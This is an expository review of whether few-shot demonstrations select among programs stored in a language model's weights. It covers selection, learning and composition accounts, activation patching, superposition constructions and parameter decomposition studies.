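# Do in-context examples select among behaviours stored in a model's shared weights?

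## What the question asks and what it assumes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into a prediction. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The weights do not change when someone uses the model, but its accuracy on a task often rises when the prompt contains a few worked input-output examples, or demonstrations. Researchers call this improvement in-context learning.

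Given the prompt "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Kenya → Nairobi, Peru →", a capable model continues with "Lima". Nothing in the prompt links Lima to Peru, so that fact came from the weights. The demonstrations supplied the relation. Without them, "Peru →" could just as well lead to a continent or to the country's name in uppercase, and three demonstrations are enough to rule out both. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested these two alternatives alongside capital cities.

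On the selection account, the weights already held a program for naming capitals, among many others, and the examples picked it out. A stored program here is an input-output computation that the weights can already carry out before the prompt arrives. The country prompt is an easy case for this account. A harder case is a prompt that pairs hostile film reviews with the label "bar" and friendly ones with some other arbitrary word. No text from training fixes what "bar" means in this prompt, so the model has to get the pairing from the demonstrations. A model that labels the next review correctly has either learned a rule from the prompt or combined abilities it already had.

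### Where the question came from

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) raised this question in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, and left it open. They typically gave the model 10 to 100 demonstrations of a task without changing its weights. A footnote explains that their terms were meant to "remain agnostic" about whether the model learns new tasks from the demonstrations or recognises patterns from training. Their discussion of limitations describes a spectrum. At one end, the demonstrations come from the same distribution as text in the training set. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns a skill from scratch. They thought that translation clearly had to be learned in training, while unscrambling words or defining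 nonsense words seemed likely to be learned on the spot. They judged rather than measured where these tasks fell, and allowed that the answer might vary from task to task.

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued more strongly that the main function of few-shot prompting is "task location in the model's existing space of learned tasks". A handful of sentence pairs cannot teach anyone French, they reasoned, so the vocabulary and grammar must already be in the weights. They then tested whether translation prompts needed the pairs at all. On Curie, the larger of the two GPT-3 models they used, a prompt containing only the French sentence and the two language names, each followed by a colon, scored 33.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Their reproduction of OpenAI's format with ten demonstrations scored 27.9. Adding one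 demonstration to the colon prompt lowered its score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story. With ten demonstrations, the colon prompt scored 33.4, about the same as with none.

These numbers support location for translation, with some exceptions. On the smaller model, the ten-demonstration prompt in OpenAI's format scored higher than the bare colon prompt, 25.1 to 23.5. The highest score was still the 38.3 that OpenAI had reported with 64 demonstrations for a model of Curie's presumed size. A larger problem is that the experiment tested only translation, where Brown and colleagues had already assumed recognition, so it didn't test the other end of their spectrum.

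The picture of a library of programs owes much to an October 2023 blog post, *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, in which Chollet compared a language model to a database of millions of "vector programs", highly non-linear functions that map the model's space of representations onto itself. Part of a prompt acts as a "program key" and part as the program's input. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, "rewrite this in the style of" is the key, while "Shakespeare" and the poem are inputs. Chollet also described the database as "continuous" and "interpolative". A reworded request retrieves a nearby program that behaves a little differently, and a prompt can retrieve programs between the stored ones, so a user can get more out of the model than training put in. This doesn't fit well with the idea of picking an item from a list. Chollet's example uses an instruction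 and no demonstrations, he offered no experiment, and he called the analogy "only a mental model".

### Selection, learning and composition

Two rival accounts compete with selection. On the learning account, the weights hold a general learning procedure, which builds a new input-output rule from the demonstrations, much as a statistician fits a regression to data. On the composition account, the demonstrations pick out a combination of stored programs, and the combination itself need never have occurred in training. Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, put all three into one notation. Write *d* for the demonstrations, *x* for the new input, *r* for the response and *τ* for a task. A model that has learned the task in context then satisfies, approximately,

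*p*(*r* | *d*, *x*) ≈ Σ_τ *p*_τ(*r* | *x*) · *p*(*τ* | *d*, *x*),

where the first factor is the probability of the response if the task is *τ*, and the second is the probability of *τ* given the prompt. With enough demonstrations one task takes nearly all the weight. The accounts differ over which tasks can receive it. Selection limits them to tasks from training. Composition adds chains of such tasks, in which one program works on the output of another. Learning also admits tasks that no such chain produces.

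The three accounts therefore make different predictions. A model that only selects should fail on a new chain of familiar steps. Only a model with a general learning procedure should be able to learn a learnable rule with unfamiliar parts. Only the composition account predicts that a model will succeed on the new chain but fail on the unfamiliar parts. Li and colleagues built both kinds of task from ordinary text classification. For the first, they kept the reviews and replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens, so that "cold movie" maps to "negative" and then to "bar". For the second, they kept the labels and used a fixed function to turn the reviews into nonsense text. LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, averaged above 80% on the first kind (in macro-averaged F1, a measure of classification accuracy) and stayed near or below chance on the second.

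They read the result as evidence for composition. It is strong evidence against pure selection but weaker evidence against learning, for two reasons. First, the nonsense tasks were hard. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, reached only about 50% accuracy when fitted to the same pairs, compared with 41% for guessing. Second, a learning procedure might operate on the model's internal representation of what a review means. Such a procedure would cope with new labels but fail on nonsense, as LLaMA2 did.

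Part of the disagreement is about the word "learning". Sewon Min, a researcher who has argued for the location view, told The Gradient in *In-Context Learning, In Context* that if learning means gaining an ability the model did not have before, it has to involve gradient updates, the changes made to weights in training. By that definition, no prompt could produce learning. One could also settle the question the opposite way, by counting "work out a rule from these pairs and apply it" as one more stored program. Every possible result would then count as selection. The selection claim has content only if a stored program means a program for the task itself, such as naming capitals, and if a model could turn out to perform some tasks in context without one.

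Recent work suggests that no single answer will cover all models. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used prompts in which copying a nearby demonstration gives one answer and following the rule gives another. Of 17 models, about a third preferred the copied answer, and most of the others preferred the answer that fitted the rule. Demonstrations can thus also make copying possible, and ordinary accuracy scores do not separate this from their other effects. Training can also shift how far a model relies on its weights or on its prompt, although the evidence here comes from supporting documents rather than demonstrations. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on questions with eight accompanying documents, of which none, four or all came from the relevant field. Training with more documents from that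 field made the models better at using supporting documents later, but worse when they had none.

### Inside a transformer

To go beyond behaviour, researchers look at what the network computes between the prompt and the answer. Nearly all the models in question are transformers, and most of this work uses the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The numbers that the network computes on a particular input are its activations, which, unlike the weights, differ from prompt to prompt. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as a code for the token. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original code and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can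 have tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions. Leaving out some scaling, a head adds to position *i* the vector

*W*_O *W*_V Σ_j *A*_ij *x*_j,

where *x*_j is the residual stream at position *j*, the two matrices *W* are weights, and *A*_ij is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*. The model computes the shares afresh for every prompt. The matrices determine what the head carries over, and they stay the same. The layer's other part, the feed-forward block (or MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the logits into probabilities.

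The demonstrations about France, Japan and Kenya cannot change the model's weights, so they affect the prediction of "Lima" only through activations. Feed-forward blocks process each position separately, so only attention heads can carry information from the demonstrations to the position where the model makes its prediction.

Activation patching is the standard way to find out what an activation does. The experimenter copies the activation from one run of the model into another and observes the effect on the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter saves the activations from the first prompt, then runs the model on the second while replacing one activation with its saved counterpart. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation carried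 information about the landmark. The prompts share everything else, such as language and grammar, so the method detects only what differs between them. For in-context learning, an experimenter can save an activation from the country prompt, insert it into a run on a bare "Peru →", and see whether "Lima" becomes more likely.

Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree. If an output needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone does not restore the output, even though A is part of the mechanism. If either component is enough, breaking A alone does not change the output. Real networks contain such redundancy, and some attention heads take over when an experimenter disables another.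 A null result is therefore poor evidence that a component plays no part, and a positive result holds only for prompts like those tested.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that when researchers piece together a mechanism by patching one site at a time, they can also miss interactions between two sites. In 171 of 185 runs on three models, the predicted interaction was over ten times more visible when both sites were patched together. In practice, the effect of missing an interaction may sometimes be small. For one pair of heads in a well-known GPT-2 circuit, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size, though they treat this result as exploratory.

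### Three meanings of superposition

The idea that the same weights hold many programs is often called "superposition", but the literature uses that word for at least three different things.

Feature superposition concerns activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the term for a network that represents more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions. The network gives the features nearly orthogonal directions, which causes some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks and thought it "very unclear" what to generalise to real ones.

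Circuits in superposition are computations that share weights. In an early version, *Superposition of many models into one* (Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues, 2019) stored several models in one set of parameters and retrieved each with its own context vector. For a single layer, applying the vector for model *k* to an input *x* gives *y* = *W*(*k*)*x* + *ε*, the output of model *k* plus noise from all the others. This closely resembles selection by in-context examples, except that the context vector is supplied, so the network doesn't have to work out from demonstrations which one to use. More recently, the Alignment Forum post *Circuits in Superposition 2* described a way to pack many small networks into a large one, provided only a few are active on any input.

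Task superposition, finally, is a property of a model's outputs. Xiong and colleagues found that when a prompt mixes demonstrations of several tasks, a model may spread its probability over the answers to more than one of them. They distinguish this from feature superposition, calling task superposition a macroscopic observation and feature superposition a microscopic one.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. A network can pack its features tightly and still run a single general procedure on all of them. A layer may also store far more features than it can run circuits. In the construction just described, the number of features grows exponentially with the layer's width, while the number of circuits grows only with the square of the width. Task superposition in the outputs doesn't show that tasks share weights, because a machine that kept every program on separate hardware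 and averaged their answers would show it perfectly.

### What the selection account needs

The selection account is a chain of four claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

The first assumption, storage, is that the weights can already carry out the task before the demonstrations arrive, and that the computation is separate enough from others for a prompt to call on it alone. A good zero-shot score (one obtained without demonstrations) is evidence of the ability, as in Reynolds and McDonell's translation test, but a bad score does not rule it out, because the model may have the ability and the prompt may not cue it. The stronger claim that many such computations overlap in the same parameters needs evidence from the weights or from interventions on them.

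The model must also infer the task, narrowing the possibilities from "a word follows a country" to "its capital follows". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, treat this as inference about a hidden concept that the examples share. Inference alone does not favour selection over learning, since a learning procedure also has to extract information from the pairs.

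The model then has to represent the result of that inference as a pattern of activations that stands for the task and not just for the particular countries in the prompt. Researchers can test this by patching the pattern into a run that has no demonstrations. If the model then performs the task, that would show that the pattern can cause the behaviour, though a pattern that carries a newly built rule might pass the same test.

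Finally, later layers must respond to the signal by executing the program it stands for on inputs that the demonstrations did not include. Being able to decode the task from the signal is weak evidence of this, because later layers may not use the signal. If inserting the signal makes the model output "Lima" for Peru but fails to produce the correct capital for most other countries, the model has identified the task without reliably performing it.

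## How one set of weights could hold many features and programs

The storage claim requires that many computations can overlap in one set of weights without ruining each other. Feature superposition is the simplest case, because the network only has to store and recover a set of values. Even this depends on few items being in use at once and on the network being able to remove small errors. Every construction below depends on the same two conditions.

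### Storing more features than dimensions

In their toy models, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to squeeze *n* features into a smaller number of dimensions and then recover them. Each feature *x*_i is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*).

Each feature has one column in the matrix *W*, which can be pictured as an arrow *W*_i in the smaller space. The product *Wx* adds up the arrows of the active features, each scaled by its feature's value. Multiplying by *W*ᵀ then measures how far this sum points along each arrow. The network adds a learned constant, the bias *b*_i, to each result, and the ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between *x*′ and *x*, giving more weight to features the experimenter marked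 as important.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps as many of the most important features as it has dimensions and drops the rest, because features interfere with each other. In the linear network, features *i* and *j* add a loss proportional to (*W*_j · *W*_i)², so any overlap between their arrows, positive or negative, increases the loss. With the ReLU, the loss when only feature *i* is active, at value 1, becomes ReLU(*W*_j · *W*_i + *b*_j)². This is zero if the overlap is negative, or if it is positive but small enough for a negative bias to cancel it. Arrows can then overlap without increasing the loss, as long as their features rarely occur together.

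Sparsity therefore determines how much features share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features of varying importance and two dimensions. When the features were dense, the two most important each got their own dimension, and the network ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, the four most important features shared the two dimensions in pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. Each pair fits in one dimension, but its features cancel out if both are active. At 90% sparsity, the network represented all five features, with their directions forming a pentagon.

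The pentagon is small enough to work through by hand. Give every arrow length 1. Neighbouring arrows are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31, while the others are 144° apart and overlap by about −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, then *W*ᵀ*Wx* gives the following values, in order around the pentagon:

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31.

A bias of −0.31 changes these to 0.69, 0, −1.12, −1.12, 0, and the ReLU leaves 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0, so only the right feature is on. Multiplying by 1.45 restores its value to 1, and the network can do this itself by making its arrows longer and its bias larger. However, the bias also erases feature 1 whenever its true value is below 0.31.

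With two active features, the outcome depends on whether they are neighbours. If neighbouring features 1 and 2 both have value 1, they both come out at 1 after the bias, and the rest come out at zero. But if features 1 and 3 are active, their arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points at feature 2, and the values of the five features before the bias are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. After the same bias, features 1 and 3 come out at zero, and only feature 2, which was absent, stays on. No other bias would solve this, because a feature needs a threshold of at least 0.62 to stay off when its two neighbours are active, and a threshold below 0.19 to stay on alongside a feature 144° away.

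Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, turned this kind of check into a general test for features that are either on or off. For each arrow, the test adds the *k* largest positive overlaps with other arrows to the sizes of the *k* − 1 largest negative ones. The set tolerates any *k* active features if this total is less than the arrow's squared length for every arrow. For the pentagon, *k* = 1 gives 0.31, which passes, and *k* = 2 gives 0.31 + 0.31 + 0.81 = 1.43, which fails.

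They also showed that the number of active features a network can always recover is much smaller than the number it can usually recover. In *d* dimensions, even with the most evenly spread arrows, the network can recover every combination of active features only up to a number of order √*d*. If the active features are random, it recovers them with high probability up to a number of order *d*/log *n*. For 50 such arrows in 25 dimensions, recovery is guaranteed for at most three active features, yet in one of their illustrations the network recovers all six.

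### From storing features to computing with them

Elhage and colleagues took a step from recovering feature values to computing something new from them by training networks to output the absolute values of their features. Computing one absolute value normally takes two neurons (each a weighted sum followed by a ReLU), because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), but they found that networks could put these small circuits in superposition too.

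*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general treatment based on logic gates. The network receives *m* inputs that are each on or off, and must compute for every pair whether both are on. One neuron is enough for a single pair, since ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) equals 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. But 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs, so using a separate neuron for each pair would take 4,950 neurons.

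Their construction saves neurons by using each one for many pairs of inputs. A neuron reads a small random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it responds only if at least two inputs in its subset are on. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both input 1 and input 2 shows whether both are on. If they are, all these neurons respond. If only input 1 is on, a neuron responds only if its subset contains another active input, which is rare when few inputs are active, so the average stays close to zero. Even when the inputs are in superposition, the number of neurons grows no faster than about *m*^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, while the number of pairs grows as *m*².

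Hänni and colleagues required that a fixed weighted sum of the neurons give the right answer on every input, to within a small error, so that later layers could use the result. Under a common weaker standard, a threshold only has to separate "on" from "off". They proved that even when two features meet the weaker standard, there may be no feed-forward layer that can compute their AND to that standard. This is one reason why decoding a task from a model's activations is weak evidence that later layers use it.

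They also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already represents all the ANDs, meaning that each pair's AND can be read out with a suitable weighted sum. This makes it more plausible that real networks use such gates, because training would not have to build them from scratch. It also weakens one kind of evidence for stored programs, because reading an AND out of a trained network does not show that training put it there or that the network uses it.

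In a deep network, errors also carry over from each layer to the next. Hänni and colleagues added layers that correct these errors, which lets a network of width *d* imitate a many-layered logic circuit of width about *d*^1.5. Their proof covers on/off features in very wide networks and gives little indication of what width is sufficient.

### Packing whole networks into a larger one

Circuits in superposition extend the idea from single gates to whole small networks. Suppose a large network with *D* neurons per layer has to hold *T* of these circuits, each with *d* neurons per layer. *D* is less than *Td*, so the circuits cannot all have their own neurons. At most *z* circuits are active on any one input.

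In the current version of the construction, every circuit neuron has copies on several neurons of the large network, say *s* of them, and averaging the copies gives its value. Any two circuits overlap in at most one of these copies, so a single active circuit can shift another circuit's average by at most 1/*s* of its own signal. The weights of a large layer are then a sum over all the circuits,

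*W* = Σ_t *E*_t *w*_t *U*_t,

where *U*_t reads circuit *t*'s values from the previous layer, *w*_t is the circuit's own weight matrix, and *E*_t writes the result onto the circuit's neurons in the next layer. The large network literally holds the sum of many programs in one matrix.

The number of circuits that fit depends on the number of parameters, not the number of neurons. Most circuits are idle at any moment, so a neuron can serve different circuits on different inputs, but the weights must specify every circuit whether it is running or not. Describing unrelated circuits together takes as much information as describing each one separately, and the large network cannot hold more information than its parameters do. A large layer has *D*² weights and a circuit layer has *d*², and the limit on *T* is roughly *D*²/(*z*²*d*²), again ignoring logarithmic factors. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas,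 2025) cites a similar result by Adler and Shavit for logic gates. Computing *m*′ pairwise ANDs takes on the order of *m*′ parameters but only √*m*′ neurons, up to logarithmic factors.

The first version of the construction, from 2024, reached about the same capacity, but its error calculation was wrong for networks with several layers. An active circuit leaks a little of its signal into idle circuits that share its neurons. Switching a circuit off sets its activations to zero but leaves its weights in the sum, where they process the leaked signal and pass it on to the next layer. Some of it returns to the active circuits as noise. Since idle circuits far outnumber active ones, these contributions add up, and if nothing suppresses them, the error grows by a factor of about √(*Td*/*D*) per layer. This factor is greater than 1 whenever circuits have to share neurons, so the noise would always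 overtake the signal in a deep enough network.

The corrected version stops most of this noise at the ReLU. Each circuit uses only a small fraction of the large network's neurons, and an idle circuit must output exactly zero when it receives a small disturbance. A neuron that serves only idle circuits therefore stays off and passes on no noise. Noise gets through only at the neurons of active circuits. From the second layer onwards, its typical size in those circuits is about √((*l* − 1)*zTd*²/*D*²) at layer *l*, so it grows only as the square root of depth. The allocation of neurons also changes from layer to layer, so that the same circuits don't keep sharing neurons and disturbing each other.

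In theory, this works as long as the noise never becomes large enough to switch on idle neurons. To test whether the noise stays small enough, the designers set a network's weights by hand, packing 557 four-neuron circuits into layers of 1,000 neurons. Each circuit had to rotate a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle five times in succession. The average circuit beat guessing the mean for the first three rotations, or the first four if it was the only one active. The worst circuits failed sooner. With one circuit active at a time, all 557 beat guessing for two rotations. With two active, they all beat it for only one rotation, and with three active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation.

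The failures occurred when the noise was large enough to turn on neurons that should have been off. Those neurons let through more noise, which turned on others. The designers called this a "seizure". The framework worked only when *T*(*d*/*D*)² was below about 0.004. At this size, the limit is about 250 circuits, the number that would fit if each had four neurons to itself. The asymptotic formula, without its constants and logarithms, would give tens of thousands.

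Wider networks should do better, because the number of circuits that fit grows with the square of the width. If the threshold of 0.004 also held at a width of 10,000, sharing neurons would allow 25,000 circuits, compared with 2,500 if each circuit had its own neurons. Nobody has shown that it does. Rotations are also a demanding case because each step depends on the one before, and a shallow circuit would accumulate less noise. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt the common intuition that superposition lets a network hold an almost unlimited number of independent programs.

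A model could get around the limit if its programs were not independent. For example, a model that stores the facts that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that Paris is the capital of France could use some of the same neurons for both, since they lead to the same answer. The designers suspect that language models rely heavily on this kind of sharing, which fits some very early results from decomposing the parameters of GPT-2 Small. If they are right, an apparently large library of programs may be a smaller set of general parts used in many combinations, which is closer to the composition account than to pure selection.

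### Switching a circuit on

The rotation circuits also needed a switch. A plain rotation turns a small disturbance into another small disturbance, so an idle rotation circuit would pass noise on for ever. The designers therefore gave each circuit an indicator *α*, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it is idle. For a rotated coordinate *y*, the circuit computes

ReLU(*y* + 2*α* − 1) − *α*.

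If *α* is 1, this equals *y* for any *y* between −1 and 1. If *α* is 0, the ReLU receives *y* − 1, which is never positive in that range, so the output is zero. The circuit's weights are the same in both cases, and *α*, a single number in the activations, determines whether they have any effect. In the selection account, the internal task signal has this kind of control.

Such an indicator has to survive noise as well. At each layer the circuit recomputes it as

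ReLU(2*α* − 0.5) − ReLU(2*α* − 1.5),

which gives 0 for anything below 0.25 and 1 for anything above 0.75. Small errors disappear at every step. The cleaning takes two neurons, half of each circuit, and it fails once an error exceeds 0.25. The seizures seem to have begun there, with the indicators of idle circuits turning themselves on.

A more efficient design would write all the indicators into the network at the start and copy them from layer to layer. That works if the choice of circuits is known in advance, as it was here, because the experimenter set each indicator in the input. A language model that reads demonstrations has to infer the task from the prompt, which may take several layers, and any indicator it forms comes from computations that are already noisy. The construction shows how a clean signal could make a network run one of many programs, but it doesn't explain how the network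 would produce that signal.

### Retrieving a whole model with a key

Cheung and colleagues used a different kind of switch. Where the rotation network can run several circuits at once, theirs runs a single model, and the context vector, or key, determines which one. Let *W*₁ to *W*_K be the weight matrices that a layer would need for *K* different tasks, and give each task an invertible matrix *C*_k as its key. The layer stores the sum

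*W* = Σ_i *W*_i*C*_i⁻¹.

Multiplying by the key for task *k* gives

*WC*_k = *W*_k + Σ_{i≠k} *W*_i*C*_i⁻¹*C*_k.

The key cancels the inverse for the wanted matrix but leaves all the others scrambled. In the version Cheung and colleagues used for most of their experiments, a key is a random list of +1s and −1s, and applying it flips the signs of some of the layer's inputs. Flipping the same signs twice restores *W*_k, while the other models' weights end up with random signs, so their contributions largely cancel.

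The remainder is noise with an average of zero and a variance proportional to (*K* − 1)/*M*, where *M* is the number of inputs to the layer. For 50 models, this ratio is about 0.38 in a layer with 128 inputs and 0.024 in one with 2,048. In the experiments, a network learned fifty versions of a handwritten digit recognition task one after another, each with the pixels scrambled in a different order. With hidden layers of 2,048 units, accuracy on the first version was virtually unchanged after training on the other 49. Smaller networks forgot more, consistent with their higher ratio. Averaged over the last ten versions, accuracy was 97.6% with binary keys and 61.8% for an ordinary network.

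Fifty full-sized matrices can share the space of one without breaking the rule that capacity follows parameter count, because each task needs only a small part of its matrix. Images of digits occupy a small region of the space of possible inputs, and the keys move the different tasks into nearly separate regions. The keys also take up space. A binary key adds only one number per input, but a key that allows any rotation can be as large as the layer itself, which removes the saving over storing a second network.

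Cheung and colleagues showed that a single set of weights can hold many trained models and that a key can retrieve one of them, even while training continues on others. They chose the keys at random and built them into every layer, so training only had to find the weights. Their work therefore does not show that ordinary training would produce this arrangement. It also does not show that a prompt could supply the key. Performance fell when they based the keys on less exact information about the task, and they left the automatic choice of a key to future work.

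### Whether training finds such solutions

Proofs and hand-set weights show what a network can hold, but not whether gradient descent arrives at anything similar. The evidence on that from small trained networks is mixed.

Newgas trained a network on the pairwise-AND task, typically with 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and three inputs active at a time. The network learned to approximate the 4,950 ANDs with far fewer neurons than pairs. Every neuron used all the inputs, rather than a small subset as Hänni and colleagues had proposed. Each of its weights took one of two values, around 0.1 or −0.25, in no discernible pattern.

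For any pair of inputs, this divides the neurons into four groups: those with the higher weight on both inputs (A), on only the first (B₁), on only the second (B₂), and on neither (C). With a small positive bias, and ignoring the other inputs, the combination 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the many neurons in each group reduces the noise from the other inputs. Newgas argues that this works better than the sparse construction when few inputs are active, because every neuron helps to compute every pair. The network used the dense solution even when it had enough neurons to give each pair its own.

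Training did compress many computations into fewer neurons here, but the case was an easy one because each input had its own line into the network and the final read-out layer could have as many weights as it needed. The result also complicates the idea of separate programs, because no neuron in this network belongs to a particular AND, and disabling one neuron would slightly disturb thousands of ANDs. Deeper networks may behave differently, as they have to keep noise from building up. In preliminary experiments by one of the designers of the rotation network, networks with a single computing layer also learned dense connections, but they learned sparse ones when the inputs contained the sort of noise an earlier layer would produce.

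A better-known example, a toy model introduced by Braun and colleagues in 2025, has held up less well. It seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. The natural comparison is a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest, which has an average loss of 0.083 per function. When inputs were sparse, the trained model had a lower loss, so it appeared to be computing in superposition.

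Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The model passed its inputs through a random embedding whose directions were not perfectly orthogonal, so each input leaked slightly into the others. This in effect changed the network's target from ReLU(*x*) to ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*, where the matrix *M* mixes the inputs. When they trained a simplified version of the model with *M* set to zero, it no longer beat the comparison on sparse inputs. With a random *M*, the advantage grew, up to a point, as they made *M* larger.

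To test whether the mixing had only helped the network find a genuine solution, Bhagat and colleagues continued training a network on clean targets after it had been trained with mixing. It immediately returned to the level of the simple comparison, which suggests that it had not found one. The neurons also read and wrote mostly within the 50 directions in which the mixing was strongest, as one would expect if the network had been fitting *M*.

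The finding removes an example of training producing computation in superposition. It doesn't affect the mathematical constructions or bear directly on Newgas's network, which had a different task and no mixing matrix. The title includes the word "probably" because Bhagat and colleagues could not fully reconstruct the trained network's method. They derived a set of weights from *M* alone that also beat the comparison, but the trained network reached an even lower loss with sparser weights.

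## Evidence for separable programs in trained language models

The packing constructions start with a set of programs and build weights that hold them all. For a trained language model, researchers have only the finished weights and must work out whether those weights contain separate programs.

Most attempts to find separable programs in trained language models have started from activations. A sparse autoencoder, the best-known tool for sparse dictionary learning, is a small network that rebuilds a model's activations by adding up a few directions from a large learned set. By mid-2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Many of the learned directions respond to one recognisable property of the text, whereas single neurons often respond to several unrelated ones.

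*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to be cautious about concluding that the model stores these features in superposition. Neurons respond to several features even without superposition when the feature directions are all at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. Autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points have scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. And the model may not use a feature that people can describe well.

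A feature is also only a value, while the storage claim concerns computations. The computations are in the weights, and superposition makes weights hard to interpret. In the pentagon of features, for example, a connection that reads one feature also picks up each neighbour at 31% strength, so the weights contain sizeable links that serve no purpose. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) see these interference weights as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single outputs to explaining the whole model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) studies the problem in a trained network. It estimates how much each weight affects the function that the model computes and, for some weights, measures whether removing the weight makes predictions better or worse.

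### Splitting weights into parts

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components larger than single weights. The components should add up to the original weights and be as simple as possible, and only a few should be necessary on any one input. In the attribution-based version, from early 2025, each component was a full set of weights for the network. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate which components mattered most, kept a fixed number, and trained those to reproduce the original output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists this version's main faults: every component took up as much memory as the network itself, the experimenter had to choose in advance how many would be active, and gradient estimates of importance are often poor.

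Their own method splits each weight matrix into simpler pieces called subcomponents:

*W* ≈ Σ_c *U*_c *V*_cᵀ.

Each term is a rank-one matrix that measures how far the incoming activations point in the direction *V*_c and writes that amount of *U*_c to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions, so the method can in principle find computations in superposition.

A small auxiliary network predicts the importance of each subcomponent on an input *x*, a number *g*_c(*x*) between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between *g*_c(*x*) and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can be off, on or anywhere in between. A penalty on the importance values trains the auxiliary network to assign high importance to as few subcomponents as possible.

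The stochastic method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. One was the 100-function model, which Bhagat and colleagues say probably does not compute in superposition, so success there is weak evidence that the method can separate overlapping programs. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) then applied the method to GPT-2 Small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Christensen and Smith found 96 active subcomponents. One was active only on "Woods", and suppressing its direction made "golf" much less likely and had little effect on other examples. The model still named Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf, so the intervention had weakened the link from athlete to sport but not the reverse link.

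### A whole language model in pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, were the first to decompose a whole transformer language model. The model has four layers and about 28 million parameters, not counting the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors, which they did not decompose. Their method, VPD, adds to the random tests an adversary that looks for the combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose full or partial removal changes the output most.

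Such tests are necessary because a decomposition could otherwise reproduce the model's outputs perfectly without revealing anything about how the model works. It could have a separate component for every training text and use only that component on that text. If the unused components can be partly on, these components interfere with each other and the decomposition no longer reproduces the model's outputs.

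The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents across 24 weight matrices. It used about 10,000, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token position. In further runs with between half and four times as much room, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while comparable dictionary methods found more features whenever they had more room. The number in use therefore seems to depend on the model rather than the analyst's settings. The subcomponents themselves are less stable. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) report in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that the best matches between runs with different random starts had average cosine similarities of only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions.

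These counts support the idea that the model uses a small, changing part of its weights, but they don't show that the parts are in superposition. Ten thousand subcomponents across 24 matrices average about 415 per matrix, and each matrix has room for 768 at right angles to one another. Some matrices hold more than the average, but the total alone doesn't require any overlap.

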